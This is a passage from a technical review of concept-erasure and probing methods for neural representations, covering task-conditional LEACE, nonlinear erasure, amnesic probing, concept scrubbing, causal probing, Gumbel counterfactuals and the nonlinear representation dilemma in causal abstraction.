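In November 2026, He, Li and colleagues, a group in Wuhan and Shanghai, examined the difference between erasing a concept overall and erasing it separately among examples with the same task answer. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, they imagine a hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The hospital wants to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. Chest tubes treat collapsed lungs, so the two often occur together. In the data, 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without a tube.

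These figures are enough to produce a conflict. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a pneumothorax and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube. Within each diagnosis, the average score is then the same with or without a tube. Over all images, however, it is 0.88 with a tube and 0.11 without. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. An eraser can equalise them by making the score useless for diagnosis. Otherwise it has to shift the scores within a diagnosis, and anyone who knows the diagnosis can then infer something about the tube from the score. He and colleagues proved that the conflict arises whenever task and attribute are associated.

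Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, measures the covariance between vectors and tubes separately for images with and without a pneumothorax, and removes only those two covariances. This gives a single affine map that the hospital can apply to new images without knowing the diagnosis. By design, the map keeps whatever can be inferred about the tube from the diagnosis.

They tested it on 19,237 radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

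| What the detector looks for | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (linear detector) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax (small neural network) | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear detector's score by 0.176, while the task-conditional version lowered it by 0.042. Leakage within each diagnosis was almost the same, so LEACE's larger reduction gave the hospital no more of the protection it wanted. A leakage score of 0.767 is still far above chance, because neither method stops nonlinear attackers. The neural network detector lost little under either method, so the choice matters mainly to people who train linear models. These results cover only one pair of attributes, and only 170 images show a tube but no pneumothorax.

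He and colleagues ran a broader test with four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. After LEACE, between 91.5% and 97.3% of the leakage within the task remained. They also measured the linear detector's losses on pairs of faces that differ in the hidden attribute, where their theory predicts most of the damage. The new method removed about two-thirds of this loss in the most strongly associated third of the attribute pairs, but did slightly worse than LEACE in the most weakly associated third. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement failed the statistical test they had chosen in advance, after correction for running several tests.

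The same conflict should arise in Bias in Bios, where some professions are mostly female and others mostly male. Fairness researchers already knew a version of this conflict, in which a classifier's predictions generally can't be independent of gender both overall and among people with the same true profession. The gap in true positive rates measures the second kind of independence, while LEACE is designed for the first. Task-conditional LEACE is closer to what the gap measures, but He and colleagues did not try it on the biographies.

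### Nonlinear erasure

After R-LACE had reduced linear classifiers to chance at predicting gender from GloVe word vectors, a neural network with one hidden layer still predicted it with over 90% accuracy. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to remove this nonlinear information by running R-LACE's minimax game in the larger feature space of a kernel. They then trained a network to map the result back to ordinary vectors.

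This worked against attackers who used the same kernel with the same settings. With a polynomial kernel, for example, their average accuracy at predicting gender fell from over 99% to 59%. But an attacker using a polynomial kernel with different settings scored 98%, and a network with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel the erasure used. On a test of stereotyped associations between names and fields of study, the nonlinear kernels reduced bias by about as much as the linear one.

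Belrose and colleagues suspected that the general problem has no practical solution. A representation could in principle hold a concept in encrypted form, and an erasure method would then have to break the encryption to remove the concept without damaging anything else. This is a worst case, and concepts in ordinary networks may be much easier to erase.

More recent methods try to make the whole distribution of vectors the same for every class, not just the mean. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) presented LEOPARD, which searches for a projection that does this. Their better version runs LEACE first, because matching whole distributions approximately can leave small differences in the means that a linear classifier will detect. On Bias in Bios, they kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions. A nonlinear classifier then predicted gender with 55.9% accuracy, close to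 the 53.5% expected from guessing. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%, but it was lower still with two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM (55.6%) and KRaM (51.4%).

Ravfogel returned to the problem in October 2026. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder that compresses each representation into a code, and a decoder that rebuilds the representation from the code and the concept label. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the code and the label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code can omit it but must keep everything else needed for the reconstruction. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, the code keeps all the other information and no classifier of any kind can recover the concept from it.

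On BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios, this method reduced gender accuracy to about 56% while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, the strongest earlier method, Obliviator, kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% when it could also use the profession labels. The new result brings nonlinear erasure within a few points of the profession accuracy that linear methods preserve.

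The guarantee applies to the ideal case, which training on a finite sample may not reach. The proof also assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the concept. Gender and profession are not independent in these biographies, so no method could remove all information about gender and keep all information about profession. In simulations, Simai and colleagues found that a weak dependence did correspondingly little damage.

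## Testing whether a model uses a concept

A probe can find information that has no effect on a network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a very small network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes the hidden values i + j, i + j + k, and k. Its last layer multiplies the middle value by 1 and the other two by 0, so the output is i + j + k. A probe on the first hidden value would recover i + j perfectly, although changing that value cannot alter the output.

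Something similar can happen in large models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that process both images and text, BAGEL and Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL, a probe reached at least 99.9% accuracy in the layers studied, but editing the representations had no selective effect on the output. A probe was equally accurate in Chameleon-7B, where editing a single direction did have a selective effect.

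### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a model uses a property for its task, erasing that property should make it perform worse. They tested this on BERT, which is trained to predict hidden words. They used INLP to erase properties from the vectors in BERT's last layer, passed the altered vectors to the component that picks a word, and measured how often it still picked the right one. In the main experiment, the word BERT had to predict was not hidden, so its accuracy before erasure was 94%.

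"Amnesic Probing" includes two controls, because almost any damage to a vector can lower accuracy. The first removes random directions, as many as were removed to erase the concept. The second attaches the correct label to each altered vector as extra numbers and retrains the component that predicts words. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the loss.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
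|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase beginnings | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase ends | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe detected phrase beginnings with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet erasing this information did not harm BERT's word prediction. Erasing the 12 coarse parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. Restoring the part-of-speech labels brought accuracy back to 97%. The result for dependency labels is much less informative because INLP had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Random removal was almost as destructive, and restoring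 the labels brought accuracy back only to 74%.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much the property mattered for word prediction. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundary result alone shows that a model doesn't always use information that a probe can find.

Erasing coarse part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words from 57% to 33%. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". English has few conjunctions, so knowing that the missing word is a conjunction almost identifies it, whereas knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands of candidates.

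A negative result applies only to the layer where the concept was erased. Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT used phrase boundaries only before its last layer, and erasing them from middle layers made it somewhat less accurate at predicting hidden words. A positive result can also mislead, because INLP removes whatever correlates with the property along with the property itself.

### A more precise eraser

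In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with 18 tags and unmasked words. They erased the tags from one layer at a time and let the later layers run as usual. After 20 rounds, INLP had cut the rank of the representations by 360, almost half of BERT's dimensions. A linear classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one. LEACE cut the rank by only 17, because 18 class means can differ in at most 17 independent directions.

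The two methods gave different results for where BERT relies on parts of speech. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues trusted the LEACE result because INLP removes hundreds of dimensions, and the effect of removing that many is hard to attribute to one concept. Elazar and colleagues' original INLP experiment had also pointed to layer 11 for visible words. They had compared the damage from INLP with the damage from removing the same number of random dimensions, which may have cancelled out some of the unintended damage.

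A crude eraser overstates a concept's importance because the measured loss includes the effect of deleting other information too. In the earlier example with a concept z and unrelated noise n, INLP deletes both. If a model needed n for its task, the errors caused by losing n would look like reliance on z.

Erasing a concept from one layer also leaves later layers free to work it out again from the rest of the vectors. Concept scrubbing, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, therefore erases it at every layer in sequence:

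1. Fit LEACE to the vectors entering the first layer, and apply it.
2. Run that layer on the erased vectors.
3. Fit a new LEACE to the result, apply it, and continue in the same way to the last layer.

The order matters because each erasure changes the input to later layers, so erasers fitted to the original model might miss part of the concept. INLP is too damaging for this procedure because using it at several layers turns a model's output into gibberish.

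They scrubbed information about parts of speech from seven language models, fitting the erasers on about four million tokens (words or pieces of words) and testing the models on about four million more. The scores below are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
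| Untouched | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Random erasure did not change LLaMA 7B's loss. Erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE raised the loss by 1.04 bits per byte. Erasing it with SAL, an older method that ignores correlations between features, raised the loss by 2.55, so an experiment with SAL alone would have made parts of speech look about two and a half times as important. SAL also left LLaMA worse at predicting tokens than a baseline that ignores the context and uses only each token's overall frequency.

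LEACE did the same to Pythia 12B, which suggests that it causes unintended damage too, since a model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do at least as well as one with no context. The later layers were probably receiving vectors unlike any in training. Random erasure is a weak control for this, because a few random directions out of thousands carry very little of the variation in the vectors. The models may also still use traces of the concept that linear classifiers cannot detect, which would make the measured effect too small. The 1.04 bits therefore show that LLaMA depends heavily on the directions that carry parts of speech, but they don't measure exactly how much it depends on the concept itself.

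### Causal probing

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023), by Guerner, Liu, Svete, Cotterell and colleagues, addresses the problem of correlated properties. Suppose a model produces the verb "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, as "goes". Knowing which verb comes next then reveals its grammatical number, so removing every trace of number would also require removing the verb's identity.

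Their solution was to split each representation into a part that lies in the candidate concept subspace and a remainder, then pair parts and remainders from different contexts as if the two were independent. This breaks the correlation between number and verb. They measured information with the language model's own next-word probabilities, so they did not need a separate probe. A perfect split would meet four conditions:

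- **Erasure:** the remainder holds no information about the concept.
- **Encapsulation:** the concept part holds all of it.
- **Containment:** the concept part holds nothing else about the next word.
- **Stability:** the remainder keeps all the other information about the next word.

They used LEACE to find a single direction for verb number in English, and scored each condition on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-2 Large scored 0.78 for erasure and 0.52 for encapsulation, and Llama 2 scored 0.76 and 0.55. For grammatical gender in a French version of GPT-2, the scores were only 0.57 and 0.34.

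Guerner and colleagues then tried to control the models' choice of verb. They kept the remainder from the original context, inserted concept parts from singular or plural contexts, and checked whether the model now preferred "walks" or "walk". In English, both models matched the verb to the inserted number almost as reliably as they had originally chosen the correct verb. The method failed for French gender, which they blamed on the French model's smaller size and training set.

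They also compared their intervention with real changes to a text, using CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews in which people had rewritten one aspect, such as the food. They tried to predict how each rewrite would change a classifier's output. For a BERT classifier with a five-star scale, their intervention reduced LEACE's error about the direction of the change from 0.77 to 0.58, where 1 means that the predicted and actual directions are unrelated. INLP had a similar error, 0.60, without the intervention. For GPT-2, the error was still 0.99 with it.

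The English result shows that changing one direction is enough to control a choice between two verb forms. However, the models may not normally make the choice through that direction alone, and the recombined vectors may never occur when a model processes real text.

### The same text from an altered model

An intervention shows how an altered model behaves in general. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, again including Cotterell, asked what a particular text would have been if the altered model had produced it with the same random choices.

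To answer this, they had to separate the model's calculations from the randomness. A language model gives every possible next token w a score, ℓ(w), and samples from the resulting probabilities. An equivalent procedure adds a random number U(w) to each score and picks the highest total:

next token = the w with the largest ℓ(w) + U(w).

When independent random numbers from the Gumbel distribution are added to the tokens' scores, each token has the highest total with exactly the probability that the model gives it. Suppose "Paris" has a score of 2.0 and "Rome" 1.0, and their random numbers are 0.1 and 0.4. "Paris" has the higher total, 2.1 to 1.4. If an edit changes the scores to 1.3 and 1.8, "Rome" has the higher total with the same random numbers, 2.2 to 1.4.

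An existing text has no record of the random numbers, so Ravfogel and colleagues sample a set that would have made the original model produce each observed token, then reuse it in the altered model.

They first looked for side effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. They altered the models in several ways, including instruction tuning, steering towards honesty, and MEMIT, a method that edits a model's weights to change a specific fact. They used MEMIT to change the Louvre's location to Rome and koalas' habitat to New Zealand. For each altered model, they generated 500 continuations of Wikipedia sentences, most of which the edits should not have affected. MEMIT was the most precise method, but its texts still differed from the originals by 10–15% in edit distance. This measure exaggerates the initial change, because each new token affects all the later ones.

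They then took 75 sentences in which GPT-2 XL had placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions placed it in Rome and the rest kept it in Paris. This percentage doesn't measure how often the edited model would say "Rome" in new text, because the reused random numbers had already favoured "Paris". Other details also changed. In one sentence, Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in 1308, but in the new version Pope Hadrian established it in 1108.

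These results depend on the sampling procedure. Other procedures give each token the same probability as the Gumbel procedure does but produce different counterfactuals, and the model's output cannot show which procedure is right. Ravfogel and colleagues defended the Gumbel procedure because it is simple and has long been used in models of human choice. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the technique to student writing, to generate text rather than to explain models. Reusing the random numbers controls how closely a new version resembles the original.

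### Outside use in 2026

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used R-LACE to study whether language models represent the correctness of an answer. Their probes separated correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, in 11 models. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. After R-LACE removed the correctness direction, the scores fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in the five models on which they tested the removal.

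Cho and colleagues concluded that the subspace is necessary for detection. But R-LACE is designed to stop linear classifiers from predicting a concept, so a drop to chance accuracy mainly shows that the erasure worked. Unlike amnesic probing, the test measured a probe's accuracy rather than the models' own answers, so it can't show that the models need the subspace.

Their steering experiment is better evidence about behaviour. Adding or subtracting the direction moved Qwen2-7B's error rate between 52% and 61%, while random directions had almost no effect. They also pointed out that erasure cannot show how many dimensions a mechanism uses, since removing one direction is always enough to hide a two-valued concept from linear classifiers. To count the dimensions, they used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small set of directions whose values can be swapped between examples to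 change the prediction, and found between one and five.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested LEACE as a way of explaining individual predictions. They specified how a set of concepts influence one another and had GPT-4o write texts to match. To make a counterfactual, they changed one concept, updated the others that depend on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same background details. The resulting change in a classifier's prediction was the reference effect that each explanation method had to estimate.

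On medical posts, LEACE had an average error of 0.65, compared with 0.36 for the best method, which looks for a similar post with the changed concept. LEACE ranked the effects of two changes correctly only 46% of the time, about as often as guessing, while the best method did so 75% of the time.

Toker and colleagues used LEACE only on this dataset because they could treat erasing a symptom as equivalent to the patient not having it. Their other two datasets, job applications and interviews with nurses, include concepts such as age and race, which have no "absent" value. Even for symptoms, the two are only roughly equivalent, because LEACE gives patients with and without a headache the same average vector, which is not the vector of someone without a headache. The low score is therefore a reason not to use LEACE to predict the effect of changing a text, but it is much weaker evidence about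 whether erasure can reveal a model's dependence on a concept.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, examined LEACE's side effects in networks small enough to trace every feature. The networks represented 16 features in four dimensions, and two of the features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions. Erasing B with LEACE reduced its detection score from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance, but more than doubled the error in reconstructing A. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which doesn't cover the preservation of other features. However, an experimenter who erases B could wrongly conclude that a model relies on B when it relies on A.

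Other researchers have accepted the argument behind amnesic probing without using the method. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) cites it to support the claim that a model may not rely on what a probe can decode. The paper measures how strongly the training loss responds to changes along a concept's directions, without erasing the concept. Alex Warstadt, a coauthor, had also worked on *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only for generating hypotheses and lists erasure and causal probing among the ways to test them. Another review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, does not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability and cites Elazar and colleagues for a causal version.

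### The non-linear representation dilemma

Some researchers want to show more than reliance on a concept. They want to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, an approach known as causal abstraction. The usual test has four steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs and record the hidden vectors.
2. Use a reversible function, the alignment map, to translate each vector into new numbers, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm.
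3. Copy those numbers from the second input into the first, translate back, and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Most researchers use linear alignment maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require maps to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), including Pimentel, proved that with unrestricted maps, almost any network matches any algorithm. Their main assumptions are that no two inputs share a hidden vector, as in the 2020 theorem, and that some hidden vector produces each possible output. Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its vector, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce a vector that leads the network to the required answer. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the map performs.

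They first tested this on a task with two pairs of objects, where the network must detect whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An earlier study had found that the first layer fitted the proposed algorithm best, but this pattern disappeared with more flexible maps. Even in networks with random weights, more than 80% of the swaps gave the predicted output.

They then tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". With nonlinear maps, a randomly initialised model matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps. Nonlinear maps could also match the smallest trained models to the algorithm, although those models cannot do the task.

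The theorem does not apply if the maps are restricted to linear functions, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, but the conclusion then assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they do not always do so. More complex maps would capture nonlinear information, but there is no principled limit on how complex they should be. Cho and colleagues used a linear map in their alignment search, so the theorem does not undermine the search, but the search relies on the same assumption. Amnesic probing does not try to match a model to an algorithm, but its negative results have a related weakness, because a model may use a nonlinear version of a concept that linear erasure leaves in place.

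Sutter and colleagues found that as the Pythia models trained, simpler maps became enough for a perfect match. Researchers could therefore partly address the problem by reporting how complex a map has to be and comparing that with what a random network needs, much as *Pareto Probing* did for probes. A simpler map for the trained network would show that training had made the algorithm's variables easier to extract and manipulate, but not that the network uses that algorithm to compute its answers.
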